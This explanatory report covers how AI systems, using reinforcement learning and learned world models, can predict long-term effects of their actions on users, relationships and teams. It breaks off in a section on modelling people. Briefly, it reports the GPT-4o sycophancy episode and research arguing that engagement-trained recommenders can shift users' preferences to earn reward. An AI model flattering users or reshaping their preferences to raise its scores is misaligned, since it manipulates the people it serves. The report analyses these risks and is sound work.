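# Modelling the long-term effects of AI actions on users: learned world models, planning and social outcomes

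## What it means to model an action's long-term effects on people

An AI system that talks with people, or chooses which posts and videos they see, continues to affect them afterwards. It can change what they believe, what they want, how they spend their time and how they treat one another. Modelling these long-term effects means predicting them before the system acts, so that the predictions can guide its choice of action. Most of the mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take.

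Suppose one member of a five-person work team is furious with a colleague and asks an AI assistant for help with an angry message. The assistant can write it, write a softer version, or suggest that the two talk instead. The user rates the reply immediately with a thumbs up or down. The effect on the working relationship appears after some weeks, and the effect on the team's habits, such as whether people now fight in writing or stop raising complaints, appears after months. These intervals are assumed for the example.

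A system that learns from the rating alone will drift towards whatever pleases the sender in the moment. Something like this happened in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made its replies too supportive and insincere. OpenAI's account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. This is the developer's own diagnosis, not the result of a controlled experiment, but it closely describes the gap between a rating and a later effect.

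### The decision process

The standard description of acting over time is the Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build it from five parts:

- a set of states S. A state is the situation at one moment: who in the team trusts whom, who is under deadline, what the sender has just typed;
- a set of actions A, here the assistant's three options;
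- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ follows when the system takes action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a), the score for one step, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example this is the sender's rating;
- a discount factor γ (gamma), at least 0 and less than 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards to come:

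V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …], starting from state s.

To compare the options in one state, we also fix the first action. This gives the action value Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), which is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The angry message may well have the highest immediate reward of the three options and still have the lowest action value.

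The Markov assumption is a strong one. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes it as the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and the action, so knowing earlier states would not improve the prediction. If two colleagues quarrelled last month, the assumption can hold for them only if the "present state" includes the quarrel and whether an apology followed.

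No assistant observes all of that. The partially observed form of the process adds a set of possible observations and a function O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. Since the true state stays hidden, the system works from a belief state b, a probability for every state that might be the true one, and revises it after each step:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), with the sum over all s.

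Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The goal is the third square, and the other three look alike. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise. At the ends of the row, a blocked move leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts out equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal, and the probabilities for those squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736, so the agent is probably on square 4, even though that square looks the same as squares 1 and 2.

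The colleague in the team example never appears in the conversation, so the assistant must rely on the same sort of indirect evidence. If the sender returns the next morning for help with a report the two are writing together, that is weak evidence against a rupture. The assistant's actions can also produce evidence. The framework doesn't separate acting to change the world from acting to gain information, because every action does some of both. For example, asking the sender what the colleague actually did helps the assistant narrow down the state, and having to answer may calm the sender.

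### How far ahead the discount factor reaches

A reward k steps ahead has weight γᵏ in the sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with γ near zero as short-sighted and one with γ near one as giving future rewards more weight. How far ahead an agent looks is usually summarised by its effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. A reward 69 steps ahead has half the weight of an immediate one, and the first 100 steps carry about 63 per cent of the total weight.

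The discounted sum also equals the expected undiscounted reward of a process that stops with probability 1−γ at every step, and so lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. For this reason, *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) treats the common label "infinite horizon" as a mistake.

Converting a horizon from steps to days requires deciding how long a step is. If one step is one exchange with the assistant, and the sender has ten exchanges every working day, then four weeks are 200 steps and six months are about 1,250.

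| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of an effect after four weeks | Weight of an effect after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.0000000007 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.13 | 0.0000035 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Planning over long periods with short time steps requires a discount factor very close to one. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calculates γ ≈ 0.999998 for a process with hourly steps and a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Longer steps allow a lower discount factor. With weekly steps, even γ = 0.9 gives an effective horizon of ten weeks, but each prediction must then cover a week of human interactions.

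The choice can depend on the discount factor γ, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the angry message is rated 0.9 and the suggestion to talk 0.5, but talking also brings an expected gain of 0.5 in the relationship, counted once, after 200 steps. The suggestion to talk then scores higher if 0.5 × γ²⁰⁰ is greater than 0.4, the gap between the two ratings. The left side is 0.07 at γ = 0.99, so the angry message scores higher, but at γ = 0.999 it is 0.41, which is just enough to favour the suggestion to talk.

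But relationships last, and a lasting gain counts again at every later step. A gain of d per step from step 200 onwards is worth γ²⁰⁰ × d/(1−γ), or 13.4d at γ = 0.99, so a d of 0.03 is enough to change which action has the higher value. Whether the reward includes the relationship at all therefore matters at least as much as how steeply the model discounts the future. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the sender does not include it.

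Raising γ does not always favour the patient choice either. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fork whose right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Their discounted sum is 50γ − 50γ², which is 12.5 at γ = 0.5 but only 4.5 at both 0.1 and 0.9. The best policy takes the left branch when γ is very small or very large, and the right branch in between. Similarly, a horizon that includes the sender's relief the next day but not the estrangement a month later could lead to worse choices than the rating alone would.

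Developers can also exclude later effects without changing γ. Many decision processes are episodic, meaning they end at a terminal state. If the episode ends when the chat window closes, nothing that happens in the team afterwards counts.

### Learning with and without a model

When the transition probabilities and rewards are known, a system can calculate the best policy. For people they are unknown, so the system has to learn from data. Chen and colleagues distinguish two main ways to do this. Model-free methods, such as Q-learning, estimate values or a policy directly from experience. Model-based methods first estimate the transitions (and the rewards, if unknown) and then plan as though the estimates were accurate.

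To learn that suggesting a conversation helps, a model-free assistant would have to receive the later benefit as reward, across a great many teams. A model-based assistant could learn from any record of how colleagues behave after a harsh message, even one kept for another purpose, and combine what it has learned when a request comes in. In general, developers can reuse a learned model for a new task without collecting new data. Models also make better use of scarce data. Model-based algorithms need more memory and computation than standard Q-learning, but in each of the main settings the monograph covers, they reach the best possible accuracy for a given number of samples, which Q-learning sometimes does not. Those results apply to processes with a finite list of states and actions, and nobody has such a list for a team.

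The settings differ in how the learner gets its data. With a simulator, it can try any action in any state any number of times. An online learner learns from its own actions as they happen, and an offline learner has only a fixed log of what some earlier system did. No one can return a real team to the morning before the message and try the softer version, so a simulator is available only if someone has built simulated people.

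A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes after an action. Planning means choosing an action by comparing the futures that the model predicts for each candidate. Each of these futures is a rollout, a chain in which each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey preprint that has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes models that are good at predicting one step from models that are fit for rollouts. For rollouts, it requires predictions to stay usable over many steps, change in a sensible direction when the action changes, and respect the rules of the domain. A model that forecast the same mild awkwardness after all three of the assistant's options might be right on average but would be useless for choosing between them.

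Looking further ahead also helps only while the predictions remain accurate. *POMRL* (2022) shows that when a learner has estimated its model from few samples, the best planning horizon can be shorter than the horizon over which its results are evaluated. The systems that *HaM-World* (2026) compares on control tasks look 3 to 15 steps ahead, compared with 200 and 1,250 steps in the team example.

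### The user as part of the environment

The environment of a recommender system, the software that ranks a feed or a list of products, is a person, just as a robot's environment is a room. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) defines the state as the current user with their history on the system, the action as the item shown, the reward as the user's feedback, and the transition as the recommendation's effect on the user. *PrefRec* (2022) credits Shani and colleagues with first describing recommendation as a Markov decision process. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that typical learning algorithms treat the user's attributes as fixed, although recommendations shift them.

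Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, drop that assumption. They model the user as having a hidden internal state that includes preferences. At each step the recommender shows a list of items, the user picks one, and the internal state changes in a way that depends on the list. The researchers train a neural network on past lists and choices to infer a user's present preferences and predict the next pick. They then repeatedly feed simulated picks back into the network to project how preferences would develop under a recommender that has not yet been deployed. Such a network is a user model, a learned model of how one person responds to a system and changes through using it. The researchers still assume a known rule for how people choose given their preferences, which is a weaker assumption than knowing how preferences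 change.

When the user is part of the environment, a system can earn reward by changing the user. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems trained for long-run engagement have an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. The usual engagement scores would not show this harm, because a system could overwrite a person's preferences entirely and still score well as long as the person stayed engaged. A longer planning horizon therefore does not solve the problem on its own, and with the wrong reward it gives the system more opportunity to change the user.

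### Effects on individuals, relationships and groups

Each user model above represents one person, but the angry message directly involves two people and eventually affects five. The effects differ in what changes and in who could notice.

| Effect | What changes | Who can observe it, and how | When, in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | The sender's habits, beliefs or wellbeing, such as turning to the assistant whenever angry | The sender, in a questionnaire; the platform, in its usage logs | After days or weeks of repeated use |
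| Relational | Trust, dependence or estrangement between sender and colleague | Both of them, in separate interviews; in part, the record of their messages | After weeks |
| Group | A norm, a split, the pattern of who talks to whom | All five members; a manager or researcher who can compare several teams | After months |

A relational outcome is a lasting change between two parties, and one party's report is a poor guide to it. The sender may feel that the message cleared the air while the colleague is looking for another job. The platform hears from the sender only. (The parties need not both be human. A user's growing dependence on the assistant is relational too, and there the platform's logs are much better evidence.)

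Group outcomes can't be worked out by adding up relationships either. In a team of five, all ten pairs may stay polite while the team stops discussing problems in meetings, because everyone now sends carefully drafted messages instead. Detecting that change requires looking at the team as a whole, and attributing it to the assistant requires comparison with other teams.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) sketches how one might model a small team. The hidden variables would include incentives, beliefs and the network of who interacts with whom. The observations would be communications and traces of performance, and the interventions might be task allocation or negotiated actions. The paper offers no data for this sketch and calls the extension from physical to social systems speculative. It also advises against applying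 the approach to whole societies, where a prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. This problem seems to arise to some extent in small groups too. Chu and colleagues call social transitions reflexive, because what people believe about a situation alters the situation. For example, if a colleague suspects that a machine wrote a message, the suspicion alone can change how they respond to it.

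Existing work approaches these effects from several directions. Engineers plan with learned world models such as Dreamer and MuZero, mostly in games and robot control. Others train recommenders by reinforcement learning on user models, or measure how changes to a live platform affect its users over long periods. A newer line of work builds social world models, whose state includes other people's beliefs, goals and likely reactions, and some researchers simulate entire populations using language models in place of people. Carroll and colleagues sort earlier estimates of recommenders' effects on users into analyses of logged data, simulations with hand-written user behaviour, and direct interventions on real users. Evidence beyond recommenders includes formal proofs, randomised trials of chatbot use, studies of how well anyone can predict life outcomes, and comparisons of simulated populations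 with real ones. A proof holds for the process it assumes, and a simulated user can only react in ways that somebody programmed or that a model learned from earlier data. Platform experiments and trials measure how real people respond to a changed system.

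## How planning with a learned world model works and how far ahead it reaches

Engineers have developed planning with learned world models mostly for games, simulated bodies and robot arms, where a wrong prediction shows up within seconds and a failed attempt does little harm. Neither is true of a team of colleagues, so these fields are easier settings for this kind of planning.

### From observations to an action

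The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts that most systems share: an encoder and a learned rule for predicting what comes next. Systems use these parts to plan in a repeated cycle.

1. The encoder, written q(sₜ | hₜ), turns the history of observations and actions so far, hₜ, into a latent state sₜ. This is the compressed internal description from which the model predicts. It is usually a long list of numbers that nobody has labelled.
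2. For a candidate action, the model predicts the next latent state and the reward. Some models also predict the next observation, though planning does not require it.
3. The model takes its own predicted state as input and predicts again, until the rollout is H steps long.
4. The planner scores each candidate sequence of actions and compares the scores.
5. The system carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes what really happens, and returns to step 1.

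The usual score for a sequence is

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂ᴴ⁻¹ + γᴴV̂(ŝᴴ),

where the hats mark predictions. The last term is an estimate of the value of the state in which the rollout ends. It stands for everything that happens afterwards, and a separate network usually learns it.

This example uses the angry message from the previous section, again with invented numbers. Suppose the latent state is a single number w, the trust between the sender and the colleague, which is now 0.5. The model predicts that the angry message lowers trust to 0.2 and that suggesting a talk raises it to 0.7. Two ordinary requests for help with shared work follow, and neither changes trust. The model predicts a rating of 0.3 + 0.4w for each request, because shared work goes better between people who trust each other. With two possible actions at each of three steps, a full planner would compare all eight sequences,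 but here only the first step varies.

| γ = 0.9 | Write the angry message | Suggest a talk |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted trust after step 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Predicted reward, step 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Predicted reward, step 2 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Predicted reward, step 3 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Discounted sum of the three rewards | 1.55 | 1.49 |
| Value estimate for the final state | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| The same, discounted by 0.9³ | 2.77 | 4.23 |
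| Total score | 4.32 | 5.72 |

The angry message scores slightly higher on the three rewards alone, but lower once the value estimate is included. Here, that estimate is ten times the rating for an ordinary request.

The damage to the relationship affects the latent state (trust of 0.2 instead of 0.7), the predicted rewards (0.38 instead of 0.58) and the value estimate. The planner chooses the angry message if the latent state does not represent trust, if the ratings do not depend on trust, or if the value estimate is zero because the developers treat the end of the chat as the end of the episode.

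The longer the horizon, the more a planner relies on its value estimate rather than its rollout. At γ = 0.999, a five-step rollout covers 0.5 per cent of the total weight of future rewards, and a 15-step rollout covers 1.5 per cent. If a user has ten exchanges a day with the AI, effects that take weeks to appear fall well beyond either rollout, so the planner depends almost entirely on the value estimate to account for them. The model's predictions of the next few exchanges matter mainly because they determine which state that estimate is applied to. In practice, a value estimate for relationships has to come from records that follow people for months.

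### Search before each action, or a policy trained in advance

Model-predictive control, the oldest way of using such a model, does all its planning when it has to choose an action. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) uses a common version to control a simulated robot arm. The planner draws hundreds of random action sequences, scores each with the world model, shifts its sampling towards the best ones and repeats. It then executes one step of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again, up to 100 times in an episode.

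MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, also searches before each move, but it builds a tree. Each pass starts from the current latent state and follows promising or little-tried actions down the tree. MuZero then adds one new predicted state at the end of the branch and uses that state's estimated value to update the estimates for the moves that led there. After a fixed number of passes, it plays the move it explored most. According to Zidan and colleagues, MuZero reached superhuman performance in several domains without access to the rules, using a learned model that predicts only the quantities needed for planning.

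Dreamer systems do their planning during training. The world model first learns from recorded experience. A policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic) then learn from rollouts inside the model. In use, the actor responds to the present latent state without any search. An early precedent is Richard Sutton's Dyna, which in 1990 combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* recounts. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by its own model. DreamerV3, from 2023, applied one algorithm with fixed settings to more than 150 tasks. Its actor trains by default on rollouts of only 15 steps, and the critic estimates the value of what comes later. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in September 2025, keeps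 this arrangement with a larger model. Its policy learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft from recorded play, and practised further only inside the world model.

Search requires computation at every step, but it can take on a new goal immediately. A trained policy responds quickly, but it retains the effects of any errors the model had during training. Alrasheed and colleagues combined the two in one experiment. At each step, an existing robot policy proposed eight action sequences, and the world model selected the one whose predicted outcome was closest to the target. The success rate on sixteen tasks rose from 65 to 77 per cent. On tasks with new objects or motions, it stayed near zero with or without the world model, because selection cannot help when every proposal is poor.

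This combination would suit an AI assistant, since a language model can easily write eight draft replies. Later, this report describes experiments that do something similar in conversation, looking one step ahead.

### What a model trained only on reward can lose

MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, values and the moves that search would choose. It does not have to reproduce the game screen, so it can leave out everything else, such as moving clouds in the background. This saves capacity and makes sense in a game where the score covers everything that matters.

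Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave the general principle a name in 2020, value equivalence. Take a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a number to each state. A learned model is value equivalent to the real environment for these sets if

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

averaged over the actions that the policy might choose, comes out the same under both. The transition probabilities themselves may differ. Two situations that lead to the same rewards under every relevant policy can share one latent state without any loss of accuracy in the predicted values.

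A value-equivalent model can merge situations that differ in ways people care about. If we change the example so that an ordinary request earns a rating of 0.5 however much the colleagues trust each other, the angry message scores 5.4 and the suggestion to talk scores 5.0. The gap of 0.4 is the difference between their immediate ratings, so it stays the same for any discount factor and rollout length. States with trust of 0.2 and 0.7 now lead to the same future rewards, so the model can merge them and still predict value perfectly.

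This kind of training does not directly require the model to keep information about the relationship, but some may remain by accident or because it indirectly predicts ratings. For instance, a sender who has lost a colleague's help because of a rift may come back with harder requests and rate the answers lower. The model would then represent the rift only as far as it affects the sender's ratings of the assistant.

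Models in the Dreamer line also train on observations, so their latent states tend to keep more information. A record of the quarrel, for example, helps to predict a curt email that the colleague later sends the assistant's user. But an actor trained on ratings gains nothing from this information unless the quarrel affects the ratings. Developers who want planning to take relationships into account have to include some measure of them in the reward. Training the model to predict such a measure, such as both colleagues' questionnaire answers, would keep the information in the latent state but would not by itself make the planner act on it.

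### How small prediction errors grow

Suppose now that the reward is right and the model is slightly wrong. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how wrong the predicted values can be. Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward for one step. Let ε_P be the largest L1 error in the transition probabilities, which means the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute difference between the predicted and true probability. With rewards between 0 and R_max, the error in the value of any fixed policy is at most

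ε_R/(1−γ) + γ ε_P R_max/(2(1−γ)²).

The proof is short. Write V and V̂ for the true and predicted values, and split their difference into three parts:

V − V̂ = (r − r̂) + γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂).

The reward term is at most ε_R. For the transition term, all values lie between 0 and R_max/(1−γ), so an L1 error of ε_P in the transition probabilities can change the expected next value by at most ε_P/2 times that range. This change is then multiplied by γ. The remaining term is the value error one step later, also multiplied by γ. If Δ is the largest value error, then Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_P R_max/(2(1−γ)) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the bound.

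If a model predicts rewards perfectly and has ε_P = 0.01, it puts at most half a per cent of the probability on the wrong next states. With rewards from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.45 out of a largest possible value of 10 at γ = 0.9, and 49.5 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. A tenfold increase in the effective horizon therefore raises the bound 110-fold. The guarantee is weaker still for planning, because the model's value estimates may be too high for the plan it selects and too low for the best one. The resulting loss can be twice the bound, so the guarantee is practically useless at γ = 0.99, where it allows a loss of 99 out of 100.

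Real losses are often far smaller than the bound, which assumes that every error does as much damage as possible. The damage depends on whether the situation recovers. Suppose each good exchange in a working relationship earns a reward of 1 but also carries a 0.5 per cent risk of a rupture that the model has missed. The model's one-step L1 error is 0.01, whether or not the relationship recovers. At γ = 0.99, the model predicts a value of 100. If a rupture ends all reward for good, the true value is 66.9, about 33 points lower. If the two make up by the following step, the true value is 99.5, only half a point lower. To judge whether a model of people is good enough for planning, a developer therefore needs to know which of the effects it misses are lasting, and average one-step accuracy doesn't show this.

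A different bound concerns the predicted states themselves. Suppose that each one-step prediction is off by at most ε, and that one step of the model can stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor L, its Lipschitz constant. Under the same actions, the error eₖ after k steps obeys eₖ₊₁ ≤ ε + Leₖ, which gives

eₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

In a rollout, the model uses its own predictions as input, so small one-step errors can compound. Each step adds a new error of up to ε and multiplies the existing error by up to L. With ε = 0.01, the total error after 50 steps is at most 0.10 if L = 0.9, 0.50 if L = 1, and 11.6 if L = 1.1. Differences fade when L is below 1, as a minor misunderstanding fades over a weekend, but can escalate when L is above 1. Both situations occur in teams, and the same team may move between them.

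### Why planning finds the model's mistakes

These bounds treat the policy as given, but a planner chooses its actions by searching for high predicted scores. A score can be high because the action is good or because the model overestimates it. The more candidates the planner evaluates, the more likely it is to find an overestimated one.

Suppose an assistant picks the highest-scoring of 100 drafts that are all equally good, and the model's scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the chosen draft will look about 0.25 better than it is. With 1,000 drafts, the overestimate grows to about 0.32, although the chosen draft is no better. The problem can be worse in practice, because a model has the least data on unusual actions, such as sending a colleague a kind of message no one has sent before, and its errors tend to be largest there.

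Rollouts make this harder to detect, because an error in an early step can lead to a predicted state that looks excellent but could not occur. The value estimate adds its own errors. Many systems train it partly on its own estimates for later states, so an overestimate for one state also raises the estimates for the states that lead to it.

One common remedy is to train several models on the same data and subtract a penalty wherever they disagree. This keeps the planner close to familiar actions, which can be too close. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate this with a choice between two slot-machine arms. The training data cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. The models disagree about the untried arm roughly ten times as much as about the familiar one, so with a strong enough penalty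 the system never tries it, however well it pays. Without the penalty, the system briefly tries the new arm and keeps whichever is better. When the untried arm turns out to be worse, it loses a little by checking. (An assistant that tries out an unfamiliar kind of advice makes a real user pay that price.)

### Experiments on how far predictions reach

*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction with as many difficulties removed as possible. Its physical tasks are deterministic, the model sees the complete state, and no reward or policy interferes. The study trained four types of model on the same randomly collected episodes: the recurrent model used in DreamerV3, a transformer that works like a language model, a diffusion model that predicts by gradually removing noise, and a neural ODE that learns the rate at which the state changes. Each model was given ten real steps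 and then predicted the next 90 from the actions alone.

| Mean squared error over 90 predicted steps | Recurrent | Transformer | Diffusion | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning body | 341.6 | 64.1 | 2.32 | 0.632 |
| Rotating body | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.0012 | 0.00000013 |
| Pong (Atari game) | 1,095 | 546 | 333 | 2,684 |
| Go | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.138 |

The figures are comparable only within a row. The neural ODE is extremely accurate on smooth physical motion but the worst of the four models at Pong, perhaps because, as Li and colleagues suggest, a model of gradual change predicts abrupt events poorly. Its error started low but grew exponentially with rollout length, while the other models' errors grew less. On the spinning task, errors fell after a while, probably because the body comes to rest and a motionless object is easy to predict. This fits the Lipschitz bound, in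 which old errors shrink when different states converge.

Prediction error is an imperfect measure of how well a planner chooses, though, because the planner only needs to rank the actions correctly, and it can do that with fairly inaccurate predictions. In the example with the two colleagues, the true gap in trust between the two actions is 0.5, but the planner still makes the right choice as long as the model predicts a gap above 0.11.

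Alrasheed and colleagues measured this ranking ability directly. They built predictors on five visual encoders, which are networks already trained on large collections of images or video, and used them in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. At points along successful expert demonstrations, the model predicted five steps ahead for the expert's next actions and for 100 random alternatives. The researchers scored each sequence by how close its predicted states came to an image from later in the demonstration. The plannable range is the largest tested distance to that image at which, on average, at most a tenth of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

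The range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder, while the tasks take 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but did not extend the range. Training on the model's own five-step rollouts, a standard remedy for compounding error, extended the range from five steps to ten for the most consistent encoder. Training on rollouts of up to twenty steps did not extend it further. When the rollout ran all the way to the target, the model ranked actions reliably at twenty steps or more. On recordings of a real robot arm, the five-step rollouts gave ranges of zero to five steps, although the recordings use a different robot and step length.

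To test whether prediction errors caused the failures, the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. With five-step rollouts, success still fell from 92 per cent for targets five steps away to 41 per cent for targets twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40 per cent for the farther targets, so inaccurate prediction caused hardly any of the failures there. The cause was the score, which favoured whichever plan brought the arm closest to the target within five steps. Good plans sometimes have to move the arm away first, for instance to position the gripper before grasping an object.

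Social situations often involve such detours. A frank talk between the two colleagues may make the next day more awkward, so a planner that measures friendliness after a few exchanges would reject it even if its predictions were perfect. The planner would need to score progress towards a good working relationship. A learned value estimate can in principle provide that score, but the planner in these experiments had none. The experiments also did not test value-equivalent models like MuZero's, so the range of five to ten steps is not necessarily a limit for world models in general.

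When the planner controlled the arm for a whole task, success depended on how far it looked ahead, whether it checked real outcomes, and how close its target was.

| Planner | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Five-step rollouts, no new observations after the start | 23% |
| Five-step rollouts, replanning after each real step | 30% |
| Thirty-step rollouts, no new observations after the start | 36% |
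| Thirty-step rollouts, replanning after each real step | 52% |
| Five-step rollouts, replanning, intermediate targets five steps ahead | 76% |

The thirty-step planners in the table used six times as much computation for their rollouts as the five-step planner. With the same budget as the five-step planner, thirty-step rollouts with replanning still reached 47 per cent. Replanning therefore helps most when the rollout is long enough to reach the goal. Intermediate targets helped more than anything else, but they came from an expert's successful run of the same episode. Such a run is available for a robot arm, but it is much less clear who could supply a reliable list of intermediate states between an office quarrel and a reconciliation.

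A world model's predictions can also leave out a condition that changes the real outcome. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) tested a published DreamerV3 model of a simulated two-legged walker at 13 levels of ground friction. On slippery ground, the trained walker failed, and its reward fell from about 650 to about 200. The researchers gave the world model five observations from each setting and measured how far each step of its 64-step rollouts departed from continuing the previous motion at constant speed. This departure varied with friction in the physics simulation but did not vary significantly in the model's rollouts.

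The finding may partly reflect that the model received only five observations, which cover less than one full stride and may be too short for any slipping to show. Schäfer and colleagues list this among the limits of their test, along with the use of a single walker and a single family of models. Still, looking further ahead does not fix this kind of error. Schäfer and colleagues also retrained the actor on 64-step rollouts instead of the usual 15. Training was unstable, and reward ended at about 400, compared with about 955 for the standard version. They do not claim that the missing physics caused the drop.

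Results like these support the usual practice of keeping rollouts short. The best-known argument for this practice comes from MBPO, a 2019 method whose error bound grows with the square of the horizon. MBPO therefore starts many short rollouts from real recorded states instead of running a few long ones.

Ni and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a system called NEUBAY. It learns from a fixed set of recordings, with no further practice in the environment, and trains its policy on rollouts that routinely last 64 to 512 steps. Three design choices make this possible:

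- **An ensemble of 100 models.** Each rollout uses one of them from start to finish, so the policy has to cope with many plausible versions of the environment.
- **A cut-off based on disagreement.** A rollout has no fixed length. It stops when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.
- **Layer normalisation.** This rescales the network's internal signals at every step, which caps how far the predicted state can move. Without it, predictions in the test that the researchers show began to run away after about ten steps.

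NEUBAY uses long rollouts to help keep the value estimate from becoming too optimistic, because it lacks the uncertainty penalty that would normally do this. A longer rollout replaces more of the value estimate with predicted rewards, which can be less biased. At γ = 0.99, for example, the value estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512.

Of these choices, the cut-off had the largest measured effect. On twelve datasets of simulated running, hopping and walking, the average score was 80.1. A stricter cut-off, set at the 90th percentile of disagreement on the recorded data, shortened the rollouts and reduced the score to 22.5. Using an ensemble of five models instead of 100 reduced the score from 80.1 to 65.9.

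On those twelve datasets, NEUBAY came close to the best competing method, which scored 83.6. Across all 33 datasets, it had the highest average score on seven, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It did poorly on mazes with rare rewards, where it averaged 28.8 against 64.9 for the best model-based competitor. The maze recordings cover a narrow range of behaviour, and contact with the walls makes the motion hard to predict.

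The tuning method is another reason for caution in applying this result to people. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings separately for each dataset by checking how the finished policy performed in the true environment. This is common practice in the field and harmless in a simulator. Doing the same for an office assistant would mean trying several versions on real teams, waiting some months, and keeping the least harmful one.

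The three studies on planning disagree less than their main results suggest. Alrasheed and colleagues also found that longer rollouts help, provided they reach the target. In the experiment with DreamerV3, the longer rollouts had a fixed length, and nothing checked whether the model was still reliable. NEUBAY continues each rollout only while its models' predictions are similar. This is a useful check, but it can't detect an error that all the models share. If none of the training data shows slippery ground, or a colleague who has started looking for another job, 100 models can all make the same wrong prediction with high confidence.

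### Generated worlds

Some recent world models produce video that a user can explore and change while it runs. Google DeepMind released one, Genie 4, as a research preview on 27 October 2026. Its *Genie 4* page describes a system that generates photorealistic worlds from text and image prompts. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, the system can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor.

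That comparison is hard to reconcile with the earlier announcement, Parker-Holder and Fruchter's *Genie 3* (2025), which had already claimed consistency for "a few minutes". The two figures may measure different things. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds* reported that Genie 3 used up to one minute of earlier detail to generate each new frame, and doubling that memory would give two minutes. At Genie 3's rate of 24 frames per second, one minute is 1,440 predicted frames, many more steps than in any of the experiments above.

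Consistency in this sense means that the scene still fits together, for example that a building is still there when the user turns back. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* describes lapses in Genie 4's consistency, with details that drift over time and objects that suddenly change or vanish. Genie 4 can also generate people who talk and adapt to what the user types, so a generated colleague could react to the angry message in a way that looks entirely convincing but isn't what the real colleague would do. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* makes the same point about video generators in general, that realistic futures are an unreliable basis for action if the model has lost the hidden state or the causes behind them.

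The time covered also depends on the length of each step. In the walking simulation, 64 steps last about 1.6 seconds. If each step were a week long, 64 steps would cover more than a year. But the model would then have to learn from weekly changes, and one team provides only 52 of those in a year, while the walking simulation produces 52 changes in 1.3 seconds.

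## Formal reasons why people are harder to model than physical environments

Weekly records of a team are scarce, but more of them would not solve every problem. The planners described so far rely on four assumptions: the system can infer the current state from its observations, the outcomes recorded after an action were caused by it, the environment behaves the same way whichever model is in use, and one fixed reward function scores every step. People violate all four assumptions, whereas a robot arm comes close to satisfying them.

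### Users with the same history and different lives

Two users can leave identical records for different reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of Alice and Bob, two students who have just joined a media platform. Both saw the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender's state consists of recent clicks, so the recommender predicts the same response from both to an article on federal politics, although Alice is more likely to open it.

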